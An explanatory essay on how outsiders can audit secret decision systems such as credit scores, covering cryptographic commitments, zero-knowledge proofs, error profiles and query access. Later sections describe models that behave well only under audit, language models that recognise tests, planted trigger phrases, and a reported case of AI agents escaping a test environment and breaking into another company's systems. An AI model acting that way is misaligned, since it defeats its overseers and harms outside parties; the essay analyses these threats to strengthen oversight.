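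A vendor can bind itself to a model without revealing it by using a *commitment*, which Kroll and colleagues compare to a sealed document in a safe place. The vendor runs its model file through a cryptographic function and publishes the short result. The commitment is *binding* because the vendor cannot later produce a different file that matches it, and *hiding* because nobody can work out the file from the published value. A plain hash, like those in the hash chains that protect a log, doesn't hide anything that people can guess. If the bank published the hash of its cut-off, a rival could hash every number from 100 to 999 to find the match. A commitment prevents this by mixing in a long random number that the bank keeps secret.

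Commitments are useful in court even without further cryptography. A judge can make the company open one under a confidentiality order and be sure that the company hasn't replaced a discriminatory policy with a neutral one since making the commitment. If a company had published a commitment with each new version, a judge in a case that reaches back years, like the one over nH Predict, could check that the company had produced the right old version.

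But a company can seal a meaningless file or claim to have lost the key that opens it. Kroll and colleagues point out that an authority could then punish the company and assume the worst about the contents, much as courts do when a party destroys evidence. The authority would still not know what the policy was.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the scheme Kroll and colleagues propose, the bank makes one commitment to its policy, one to the applicant's data and one to the decision. It then proves that applying the sealed policy to the sealed data gives the sealed decision. If the commitment to the policy is the same for every customer, anyone can see that the bank used one policy throughout.

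A simple case shows how hidden numbers can be checked. Suppose that under the vendor's points table, everyone starts at 700 and loses 60 points for two late payments and 28 for a card near its limit. The vendor commits to each deduction *d* by publishing 2^d × 3^r, where *r* is a secret random number.

| Hidden deduction | Published commitment |
|---|---|
| 60 for two late payments | 2^60 × 3^r |
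| 28 for the card balance | 2^28 × 3^s |
| Product of the two | 2^88 × 3^(r+s) |

The vendor tells the applicant that the deductions total 88 and gives her the sum r + s. She calculates 2^88 × 3^(r+s) and compares it with the product of the two published values. If they match, she knows that her 612 follows from the sealed table, but not how the 88 points divide between the late payments and the card.

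(With ordinary whole numbers, anyone could recover the deductions by factoring. Real systems keep only the remainder after dividing by an enormous prime number, and they choose the two bases so that nobody knows how one relates to the other.)

A proof system of this kind needs three properties, each of which protects somebody different:

- **Completeness** protects an honest vendor. If the claim is true and the vendor follows the procedure, the check always succeeds.
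- **Soundness** protects the applicant. If the deductions really added up to 78, the vendor would need a different pair of exponents that gave the same product, and finding one is not feasible.
- **Zero-knowledge** protects the trade secret. The applicant learns that the claim is true and nothing more.

Proofs about neural networks extend this idea from one sum to millions of additions and multiplications. They usually check ReLU and similar functions against a table of permitted input-output pairs.

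The zero-knowledge property covers the proof but not the scores, so a rival could still reconstruct a points table from enough customers' records and scores.

Kroll and colleagues also describe proofs about what a policy does. A bank could prove that an applicant's score would have been the same if her recorded gender were different, which an output check cannot show. The software calculates the score once with each gender, and the proof covers both calculations.

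Kroll and colleagues' most detailed example is the American diversity visa lottery, which awards about 50,000 visas a year. Some applicants suspect that the government picks the winners, and in 2012 programming errors led it to announce incorrect results. Publishing the code would not help much, because the program draws fresh random numbers each time, so nobody can reproduce a past draw. Publishing the entries would reveal who had applied. Kroll and colleagues propose that the State Department commit to its software well in advance, commit to the entries, and take its random numbers partly from a source outside its control. It could then prove that the sealed software and entries produced the announced winners. The department could still add invented entries and give any visas they won to people of its choice, which is hard to prevent.

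Other researchers have applied the same tools to secret legal processes. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* deals with court-ordered surveillance, where judges, police and companies would publish commitments to what they did and prove that their actions were consistent with one another. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* covers cases where the rules themselves are secret. A bank that hides its cut-off is in a similar position. A refused applicant would learn from its proof that the bank had followed a rule, but not what the rule was, so she could not argue against it. A regulator who had read the rule would learn much more from the same proof.

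### Proving robustness without showing the weights

In *Certified but Private*, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) combine zero-knowledge proofs with CROWN in a system called PANDA. A vendor could use it to prove that a network's decision about one applicant is robust without revealing the weights.

1. The vendor and the examiner agree on the public parts of the claim: the applicant's record, the range around it, the rule and the network's layout.
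2. The vendor runs CROWN in private and commits to its weights and to every intermediate result.
3. It proves that each step of the calculation was correct.
4. The examiner checks the proof.

PANDA saves much work because checking a line is easier than finding a good one. For a ReLU, the proof only has to show that the upper line meets the bend at both ends and that the lower line passes through zero with a slope of 0 or 1. In the toy network, this means confirming that 0.5y + 0.05 equals 0 at one end and 0.1 at the other. The shape of the bend guarantees that the lines stay on the correct sides of it between those ends. For networks that use smooth S-shaped functions, checking four points is enough. Even stating which of several cases applied at those points would leak information about the hidden weights, so Zhong and colleagues designed a check that takes the same form in every case.

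They report proving local robustness for networks with more than 2.9 million parameters in 5 minutes and checking the proofs in 10 seconds. For the largest networks, the average proving time on a single processor core ranged from 226 seconds with ReLU to 334 seconds with one of the smooth functions. The earlier system FairProof could handle only about 100 parameters.

These times are short enough for a disputed decision but rather long for routine use. CROWN alone needs under half a second for the same ReLU network, so privacy makes the vendor's work about 500 times slower. If a bank wanted a proof for each of 10,000 refusals, one core would need 26 days at 226 seconds per proof. A network for tabular credit data could be much smaller, though. PANDA took about 37 seconds on a network with three layers of 64 neurons, and at that speed the 10,000 proofs would take about four days.

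Several caveats apply to PANDA's speed. Zhong and colleagues timed simpler protocols without the zero-knowledge property, and they estimate that adding it would lengthen proving by only a small constant factor. Because proof systems work with whole numbers, the proofs concern a rounded copy of the network. The researchers tested the effect of rounding but did not prove a limit on it. PANDA also reveals the network's layout, although an owner could disguise this with dummy layers. The 2.9-million-parameter networks recognise handwritten digits, and the researchers tried PANDA only on claims that CROWN had already proved, so the results do not show how often a lender could prove what it wanted to.

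### Explanations that come with a proof

Bordt and colleagues argued that a company with something to hide can choose whichever explanation suits it. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) tries to limit that choice. Under this system, a bank commits to its model and to the settings of LIME, which explains a decision by fitting a simple formula to altered copies of a customer's record. Each refused applicant then gets a decision, an explanation and a proof that the bank ran LIME correctly on the committed model.

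LIME chooses its altered copies at random, so a dishonest bank could run it repeatedly and hand over the most flattering result. *ExpProof* prevents this by using the sum of two random numbers to determine the copies. The bank commits to one beforehand, and the applicant sends the other with her request.

The system also addresses a weakness of LIME. If an applicant is far below the cut-off, the model refuses every slightly altered copy of her record, so LIME detects no effect from any of the changes. A variant called BorderLIME moves away from her record in several random directions, in small steps, until it reaches altered records that the model would approve. It then explains the decision from the closest of these. An applicant would probably find that more useful, because it concerns the point at which a refusal becomes an approval.

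For neural networks and standard LIME, Yadav and colleagues needed at most a minute and a half to produce a proof and 0.12 seconds to check it. A bank could easily produce such proofs for customers who ask for an explanation.

A correctly computed explanation can still be a poor one. By changing the width of the neighbourhood, the bank could produce either of LIME's two earlier figures for a late payment and prove that it was computed correctly. *ExpProof* would at least make the bank commit to one width for everybody, which a regulator could choose. It also forces the bank to use the same model for decisions and explanations. This doesn't fully prevent the trick that Slack and colleagues demonstrated, because a bank could commit to a combined model that treats real and artificial records differently. The proof would then confirm that LIME's explanation was computed correctly, even though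 the model was built to make that explanation misleading.

### Models that pass an audit and fail afterwards

The most damaging objection to these methods is that a valid proof can certify a bad model. Several schemes let a company prove that its hidden model is accurate or fair on a particular set of test cases. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a company that knows the test cases in advance can prepare a model that does well on them and badly on other cases. One of the paper's models was certified as more than 99% accurate but scored below 30% on new cases from the same population.

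This can happen without anyone breaking the cryptography. The proof correctly shows that the sealed model got 99% of those cases right, just as a student who has seen the exam paper can really get full marks. Luck and colleagues imagine an insurer that saves money by refusing claims. It could pass an accuracy audit and then reject most of the claims it received. They also found that an auditor cannot rely on standard statistical comparisons of the training and test data to expose the problem.

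They reviewed nine published schemes and judged six to be at least partly vulnerable. Three clearly have the weakness. The other three leave some details open, but their descriptions suggest that they test on public datasets, which would make them vulnerable. Two of the three remaining schemes keep checking the model while it is in use, so a company cannot follow the rules only during the audit.

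Luck and colleagues' remedy is to test the model on data that is independent of both the model and its training data. The simplest way is for the company to commit to its model before the auditor collects the test cases. They prove that a model that passes such a test will also have the certified property in the wider population, up to a small error. This reply is convincing because it repairs the procedure without changing the cryptography. It makes audits more expensive, however, because an auditor cannot safely reuse a test set once the company has learned much of it, and public benchmarks are unsuitable from the start.

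Fresh lending data also arrives slowly, since it can take years to learn whether a borrower repays. An auditor could instead use older loans from another bank, provided the vendor had never seen them, but that may be hard to establish when one vendor supplies most of the market.

Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, show how an auditor can conduct such an audit while evaluating far fewer cases itself. Measuring a model's accuracy to within about one percentage point takes roughly 10,000 fresh cases. The vendor can evaluate all of them and report the results, while the auditor rechecks a random few. If the vendor has falsified 1% of the results, rechecking 300 of them will expose at least one false result about 95% of the time. The auditor still has to collect all 10,000 cases, and Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can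 generally avoid this when the cases come from the real world.

The method can also tolerate some honest disagreement about the right answer. If two doctors would disagree about whether care was necessary in 3% of cases, the auditor can detect only discrepancies of more than about six percentage points. For a tool like nH Predict, this limit could be a bigger obstacle than the cryptography.

### Whether the proof covers the model in use

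*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes what a proof would involve for a bank with a proprietary credit-risk model. An auditor asks the bank to show that a score came from the approved model and approved data. The bank sends a proof and the commitments, and the auditor never sees the model's weights.

They acknowledge a problem they call the deployment integrity gap. The proof applies to the sealed model, but the bank might run a different model for its customers and use the sealed one only for audits. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) likewise lists lying about which model is running as one way a deployer could undermine oversight. Volkswagen did something comparable with its diesel engines, whose software behaved differently during emissions tests.

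The bank could close most of this gap by issuing a proof with every decision, as Kroll and colleagues suggested. An applicant who received 612 points could then check that the sealed model had produced her score. Alternatively, the bank could run the model on special hardware that reports which program it is running. This adds far less running time than generating proofs, between about 5% and 113% in the studies that Scaramuzza and colleagues cite. But everyone would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a flaw in the chip could invalidate the guarantee.

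### What proofs cost

For small models, the resources needed to prove a single score hardly matter. Scaramuzza and colleagues measured these for two models of the kind banks use for tabular data.

| Model | Parameters | Time for a plain answer | Time to prove the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 110 | 4.7 millionths of a second | About 0.6 seconds |
| Small neural network for credit data | 7,800 | 6.7 millionths of a second | About 0.7 seconds |

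A bank that decided 10,000 applications a day could prove every decision in about two hours on a single workstation, even though the proofs take more than 100,000 times as long as the plain answers. Image-recognition networks with up to 3.5 million parameters took about 8 seconds per proof. Proving how a model handled one case is therefore much faster than proving its robustness over a range of inputs, which took PANDA several minutes for a network of similar size.

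If the same ratio applied to one of the most capable language models, proving an answer that took one second to generate would take more than a day. Weaker evidence is also slow to produce. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite a system that checks a language model by hiding test questions among the real ones, which gives a statistical assurance instead of a proof. With Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, it needed 22.1 seconds to produce each token, so a bank's refusal letter of 300 tokens would take almost two hours. Graphics chips can speed up proofs, and the software is improving, so these figures will probably fall. For now, if a company makes decisions with a frontier model, proofs are practical for a few disputed cases at most.

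Robustness proofs for such models are further off. The computation required by CROWN and PANDA grows with the cube of the number of neurons per layer, so a network ten times as wide could take a thousand times as long. It is also unclear what should be proved, because there is no agreed list of all the cover letters that mean roughly the same thing, as there is an obvious range of values near a given card balance.

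If the bank used a language model only to extract facts from documents, it could still prove the score calculation with little computation, but that proof would not show that the model had read the payslips correctly.

### A bad rule that everyone follows

All of these methods start from a written rule, and none can show whether that rule is good. Kroll and colleagues explain that a verified program matches its specification, but the specification may be vague, unlawful or bad policy. For example, an insurer could decide to end every patient's care within 1% of the length that a tool predicts, then issue valid proofs that it had followed this rule for every patient.

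How much a proof of non-discrimination shows depends on how the rule is worded. A lender might prove that its model never uses ethnicity as an input, but the model could still use the applicant's postcode, which in many cities is a good guide to ethnicity. Proving that the score stays the same when only the recorded gender changes has a similar weakness, because the model may penalise career breaks, which women take more often. A stricter rule could compare refusal rates between groups. But some gaps may reflect differences in income or debt, and the software cannot determine how large a gap the law should allow.

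Proving that a machine-learning model obeys stated rules is harder, since nobody wrote its decision rule. Kroll and colleagues conclude that policymakers have to specify which properties a model should have before anyone can prove that it has them. Laws rarely specify these in a form that a computer can use. They contain standards such as "reasonable" or "medically necessary", which courts interpret case by case. A company that has to turn "medically necessary" into a formula will make many of those judgements itself, possibly in its own favour. For this reason, Kroll and colleagues want people to keep reviewing the fairness of decisions after the fact, with the proofs as evidence.

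Like a hash chain, a proof does not check whether the data is accurate, so it would still be valid if one of the two late payments on the applicant's record was someone else's.

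## Judging a hidden system by its results and by outside tests

An outsider who wants to know whether a lender treats people fairly may learn more from its results than from its code. A table of approvals, refusals and mistakes for each group of applicants would show which groups fared worse. Cofone and Strandburg argue that a company can publish such a table without helping applicants to game the system or rivals to copy it. They want the law to require one for any decision system in which society has a significant interest.

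A rival could still learn something useful from such a table. If the table showed that the lender turned away many reliable borrowers in one group, the rival could start lending to them. This would hurt the lender but help the borrowers, and there seems to be little reason for the law to prevent it.

### What error profiles show

An error profile separately counts each group's wrongful approvals (loans to people who then default) and wrongful refusals (of people who would have repaid). A single accuracy figure can hide large differences between groups. In an example from Cofone and Strandburg, a system that is wrong 10% of the time overall is correct for 97% of one group but only 65% of another.

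Even equal error rates can hide a difference. Suppose a lender decides on 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In each group, 800 people would repay and 200 would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 780 | 720 |
| Would repay, refused (wrongful refusals) | 20 | 80 |
| Would default, approved (wrongful approvals) | 80 | 20 |
| Would default, refused | 120 | 180 |
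| **All errors** | **100** | **100** |

The lender is wrong about 10% of each group, but it refuses 10% of the reliable borrowers in group B and only 2.5% of those in group A.

The pattern in group B suggests that the lender is too cautious. It may have little data on these applicants, or its model may penalise a harmless trait that is common among them. The lender has no strong reason to fix this, because each wrongful refusal costs it only the profit on one loan. The pattern in group A suggests that the lender is too lenient, perhaps because it earns fees before borrowers default. This leniency can also harm group A. Cofone and Strandburg point out that people who get loans they can't repay end up in worse financial trouble, and that their defaults may later count against others in the same group.

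Cofone and Strandburg see opposite patterns like these as a strong sign that the company has put its own interests first. They cite COMPAS, which had similar overall error rates for Black and white defendants but more often wrongly predicted that Black defendants would reoffend and that white defendants would not.

A lopsided profile can also be justified. Criminal courts are supposed to let ten guilty people go rather than punish one innocent person, and wrongly denying food stamps to a hungry family is probably worse than giving them to a family that could manage without. But the people who choose the balance may not be the ones who suffer from it. According to Cofone and Strandburg, 99.4% to 99.9% of the predictions by PredPol, a program that forecasts crimes for the police, were false alarms. Police departments complain when such a program misses a crime, but the people it wrongly flags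 have no say.

Differences between groups can also arise without any difference in treatment. Suppose a score puts every applicant in an upper band, where 90% repay, or a lower band, where 50% repay, and the lender approves only the upper band. If 800 of 1,000 applicants in group A are in the upper band but only 500 of 1,000 in group B, the lender refuses 12% of the applicants in group A who would repay and 36% of those in group B. Yet each band has the same repayment rate in both groups, and the lender applies the same rule to everyone. The gap alone therefore doesn't prove discrimination, though somebody should still ask why so many people in group B are in the lower band.

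For this reason, it matters that Cofone and Strandburg use the profile to decide who has to explain, not who is guilty. Their scheme works in stages:

1. Every company publishes its outcomes and error rates by group, and says how it estimated them.
2. If the pattern is lopsided, the law presumes a problem and the company has to justify the pattern.
3. If the company can't, it has to disclose more, such as its data sources, parts of its code or the model itself.

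An independent auditor, an expert agency or a court could receive the later disclosures in confidence. Cofone and Strandburg admit that these intermediaries can have interests of their own, so it matters who pays the auditor.

### Counting wrongful refusals

The table shows who would have repaid, but in practice the lender never learns this about the people it refuses, because they never get a loan to repay. Its records would show 860 loans and 80 defaults in group A, and 740 loans and 20 defaults in group B, but none of the 100 wrongful refusals. Counting only the visible mistakes would suggest that the system works four times worse for group A, even though it wrongly refuses reliable borrowers in group B much more often.

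Only 2.7% of the approved borrowers in group B default, compared with 9.3% in group A, which suggests that the lender holds group B to a higher standard. This evidence is not conclusive, because if group B included many people with excellent records, its average default rate would be lower even if the lender used the same cut-off for everyone.

A lender could learn more about the applicants it refuses by approving some of them at random. If it lent to 52 of the 260 people it refused in group B, it could expect about 16 to repay and 36 to default. At €2,000 per default, it would lose €72,000, less the interest from those who repaid. Approving only people just below the cut-off, like the applicant with 612 points, would be cheaper, but the lender would learn nothing about people with much lower scores. It could also ask a credit bureau whether refused applicants borrowed elsewhere and repaid,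 though people who found another lender are probably better risks than those who did not.

Other businesses have the same problem. An employer never sees how rejected candidates would have done the job. A health insurer can learn something from appeals, but in the dispute over nH Predict it was unclear how representative the appealed denials were of all denials.

Cofone and Strandburg reply that a company that can't produce an error profile for an important system has failed a minimum standard, and that regulators might ban the system until it can. For wrongful refusals, requiring an exact count seems too strict because no lender has one, but requiring a published estimate and an explanation of the method is reasonable. Cofone and Strandburg add that anyone can compare approval rates between groups without knowing who would have repaid, and that a duty to report errors would push companies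 to start measuring them.

### What a tester can find by sending queries

Published figures come from the company, which has an interest in how they look. An outsider can gather independent evidence by sending applications to the system and recording the answers, for example by submitting the same application twice with only the applicant's gender changed. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should always get at least this much access, because such tests give concrete evidence about the particular system and work whatever is inside it. Testing also suits software better than human decision-makers, since a tester can easily put the same question to a program thousands of times.

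How much such tests reveal depends on how common a fault is. Suppose it affects a share *p* of all cases and the tester picks *n* cases at random. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Share of cases affected | Chance of finding it in 1,000 tests | Chance of finding it in 3,000 tests |
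|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

As a rule of thumb, if a fault affects a proportion p of cases, a tester needs about 3/p tests for a 95% chance of finding it at least once. A tester who finds nothing in 3,000 tests can therefore be fairly confident that the fault affects no more than one case in 1,000. But if a lender decides a million applications a year, the fault could still affect 1,000 people a year.

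Random tests are almost useless against a fault that somebody has planted. If a dishonest programmer makes the system approve anyone who types a certain phrase, a random application is unlikely to contain that phrase. A tester who suspects a particular fault can test for it directly with far fewer tests, but she has to think of it first. The formula also holds only if she recognises the fault when it appears, which is difficult when a wrongful refusal looks like any other.

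Tests with invented applicants also skip part of the process. An invented person has no account at a furniture shop, so the test can't show whether the vendor has attached someone else's late payment to a real customer's file.

One advantage of invented cases is that the vendor and the auditor can generate them from a random number that neither controls, such as a lottery result, as Couteau and colleagues describe. For a margin of one percentage point, this reduces the number of cases the auditor has to handle from the order of 10,000 to the order of 100, with the vendor again doing most of the work. The method can cover fairness between groups as well as accuracy. But the result is for invented applicants, who may not resemble real ones.

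### The case for deeper access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs more than queries. It distinguishes several levels of access, shown here with examples from lending.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Compare the decisions on matched applicants |
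| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as probabilities | See how close each refusal was |
| De facto white-box | Permission to run any analysis, but not to copy the model | Study the model on the vendor's own computers |
| White-box | All the weights, and the ability to retrain the model | Calculate which small change to a record moves the score most |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and internal test results | Find out which problems the vendor already knew about |

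Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that white-box access includes everything from the black-box and grey-box levels, but that access to documents is separate, since an auditor could have the documents without the weights, or the reverse.

The main argument against relying on queries is that a finite number of them can't guarantee anything about untested inputs without further assumptions. Casper and colleagues add that the results depend on which queries the auditor chooses, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor who sees only outputs also can't tell a sound model from a biased one whose outputs are filtered.

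With the weights, she can search for failures systematically by calculating how a tiny change in each input would move the output, then pursuing the most promising changes. She can also sometimes find evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot suspected of flattering users by adapting to their politics. Sending it thousands of questions can only produce examples of flattery. It is better evidence that the model isn't responding to users' politics if no method can tell from its internal numbers whether a user is conservative or liberal. Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are imperfect and that nobody has scaled up a thorough analysis to large models.

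Their argument is much weaker for a points table, because a tester who reconstructs it from queries knows everything she could learn from seeing the weights. The vendor would know this too, and might limit how many queries she can send.

Google took the opposite view in 2021, when it lobbied the European Union over the draft AI Act. It said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but newer evidence partly supports it.

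In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their size, their access to the audited model and the number of queries they could make. One task was to estimate how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups, using 1,650 small models with known gaps. For reasonably large auditors, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. More access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is to be expected, because the gap can be calculated from the model's outputs alone.

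Access mattered more when the auditor had to detect lies by four open-weight language models. Goyal and colleagues measured how often the auditor rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing would score 0.50. With 3,000 transcripts but no view of the model's internal layers, the auditor scored 0.90. With access to one internal layer, it scored 0.92 using only 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. Access to further layers added little. The auditor did much worse on kinds of lies it had not been trained on, averaging 0.67 even with full access and the most data.

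Goyal and colleagues conclude that negotiators can sometimes trade one resource for another. For example, a regulator who wants to know whether a lender approves men more often than women might do better to demand more queries to the model than to demand access to its weights. But the study's fairness task used artificial models with five inputs, so the exact trade-off won't carry over to a real credit score.

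### Deeper access under confidentiality

Companies object that auditors might leak their models. Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of protection, all with precedents elsewhere. An auditor could develop her analyses, perhaps on a mock version of the model, and send them to the company, which would run them on its own computers and return only the results. She could work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Or she could be bound by confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest, as financial auditors are. Casper and colleagues point out that companies already trust employees with these secrets, and that rivals regularly try to recruit those employees.

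These protections work best for large models, because an auditor in a secure room cannot memorise billions of weights. She could memorise a one-page points table, so the vendor of a simple model has to rely mostly on the law.

Companies have so far granted deeper access sparingly. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that outside access to the most advanced models was often limited to queries and depended on the developer's discretion. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) finds that companies are becoming more restrictive as competition grows, which makes query-based methods more attractive because better options are unavailable. Those most responsible for judging a system often have the least access to it. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the owner typically has access to the model's internals and a business customer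 has the logs, while a regulator investigating after an incident has only inputs and outputs unless the owner cooperates.

Some outside evaluators do get internal access. AI companies gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning traces, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. In September 2026, leading developers went further and committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, according to *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) by Apollo Research, itself an outside evaluator.

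The dispute has since shifted from evaluators' access to their freedom to publish. More than 100 researchers and other specialists signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose what access they had. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms give them less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

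A company can set narrow limits on an outside investigation. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that they could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The researchers served as what Bovens calls a forum and could ask questions, but OpenAI had helped to choose those questions.

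All of these cases involve developers of general-purpose models, who face intense public attention. A company that sells credit scores faces much less, so it seems unlikely to volunteer more information than they do.

### Systems that behave differently under test

In 2015, Volkswagen admitted fitting diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory emissions tests. The software switched on the full pollution controls during a test and cut them back on the road. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but they were not representative of emissions on the road. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions during ordinary driving.

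A lender could do the same with a scoring system. The system could recognise test applications because they may all come from one account, arrive in quick succession or contain unlikely combinations of answers. Slack and colleagues built a program to deceive explanation tools, and it relied on telling real records from artificial ones. Cen and Alur describe the results of query-based audits as "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice, but this holds only if the system treats the auditor like anyone else.

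Outputs alone may not expose the deception. In another experiment by Goyal and colleagues, a dishonest developer answered some of the auditor's queries with the model's decision on a different, chosen input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no decisions did no better than chance, however many queries she made. Seeing the model's raw score and internal layers raised her average success from 0.50 to about 0.69, which is still far from proof. So the finding that fairness audits need queries more than access applies only if the company answers honestly. When it might not, the auditor needs access to the model or a cryptographic proof that the sealed model produced each answer.

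A language model that has learned what tests look like may behave better when it recognises one, even if nobody intended this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this awareness among the reasons why testing only the finished model is not enough. For example, a model that screens CVs might recognise 200 identical CVs with different names as a bias test and rate them all alike, but still favour some names when it screens real applicants.

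Examining decisions about real customers is the equivalent of measuring emissions on the road. An auditor could pick past decisions at random from the bank's log and rerun them on the model that the bank submitted for audit. If the bank had used something else for 2% of its decisions, and this changed the scores, 150 reruns would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one mismatch. The auditor would need a complete log, and she would have to run the model herself, because a bank that supplied the reruns could copy the old scores.
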